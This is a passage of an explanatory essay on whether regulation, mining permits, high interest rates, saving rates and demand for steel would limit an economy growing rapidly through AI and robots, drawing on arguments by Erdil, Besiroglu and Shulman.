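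People disagree about whether governments would hold back growth for such reasons. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent rapid growth, because a country that allowed it would gain so much wealth and military power. They cite England, which tried to keep its industrial machinery secret by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took both abroad from the 1780s on, and Parliament had dropped the bans by the 1840s.

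Shulman also expects some places to become "regulatory havens". The United Arab Emirates attracts business by allowing fast construction, and he thinks it would allow robot factories if they could raise incomes a hundredfold. He contrasts this with nuclear power, where France built many reactors but couldn't supply the whole world with cheap electricity, and countries that rejected the technology did not become militarily helpless. A robot economy could export its products everywhere, so a few willing countries would be enough to start it.

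Both arguments are weaker for mines, because mines can't move. A haven without ore would have to buy it from countries that did restrict mining, or pay them enough to loosen their restrictions. High prices would make this easier, because Australia or Brazil would give up far more money by refusing a new mine if iron ore became ten times as expensive. Some communities would still refuse, so permits seem more likely to slow the growth and raise its cost than to stop it.

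### Interest rates and saving

High interest rates are a bigger concern for exploration than for construction. In an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, investors could increase their money by about 80% a year by building more factories, so they would expect the same return from a mine.

A mine on a known deposit could bear that cost, but it would be prohibitive for exploration, because a dollar spent looking for ore twelve years before a mine opened would have to bring in about $1,200. Companies would explore only if robots could shorten the search to a year or two. Otherwise, they would use known deposits.

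High interest rates would also make owners sell known ore sooner. An owner could sell the ore today and invest the money, so at an interest rate of 80% a year, leaving it in the ground is profitable only if its value rises at least that fast. Prices might therefore stay low until the known ore had nearly run out, then rise steeply with little warning.

Saving enough money for the investment looks less difficult. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that output could grow more than 30% a year if people saved about 20% of their income, which is normal for Western countries. They assume an AI costs $15,000 for each worker it replaces, and leave out the cost of robots. Adding Binder's $30,000 robot, which does the work of four people, would raise the necessary saving rate to about 27%. If equipment lost 30% of its value each year, the saving rate would have to be roughly twice as high. Shulman expects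 people to save more anyway when returns are high, because far more people would think it worthwhile to save for a return of 100% a year than for 2%.

### Whether anyone would want the output

Demand for steel may level off long before the ore runs out. In rich countries, the stock of steel has levelled off at about 13 tonnes per person, three times the world average, even though incomes have kept rising. Ten robots per person would add less than a tonne to that, though the equipment they worked with would add much more.

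Shulman notes that as people get richer, they spend more of their income on housing, medicine and safety. Building houses takes steel and land, but improving medicine takes much less of either. The monetary value of output could therefore keep growing after demand for metal slowed, and the scarcity of ore would then matter less.

People might also want slower growth because the changes frightened them. Shulman thinks even people enthusiastic about growth might prefer an economy that doubled every year to one that doubled every month, so that governments would have time to deal with new weapons and other dangers. He has "reasonable hope" that the world would avoid the highest possible speed. But he doubts that governments would restrict growth severely, partly because voters would want the cures for disease growth could bring.

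Military competition is the strongest reason to expect demand for metal to continue, since a country can always want more weapons than its rival has. Shulman thinks the major powers could slow down considerably if they agreed on ways to keep any of them from gaining a sudden military advantage. Without such an agreement, each would have a reason to keep building even after its citizens had everything they wanted.
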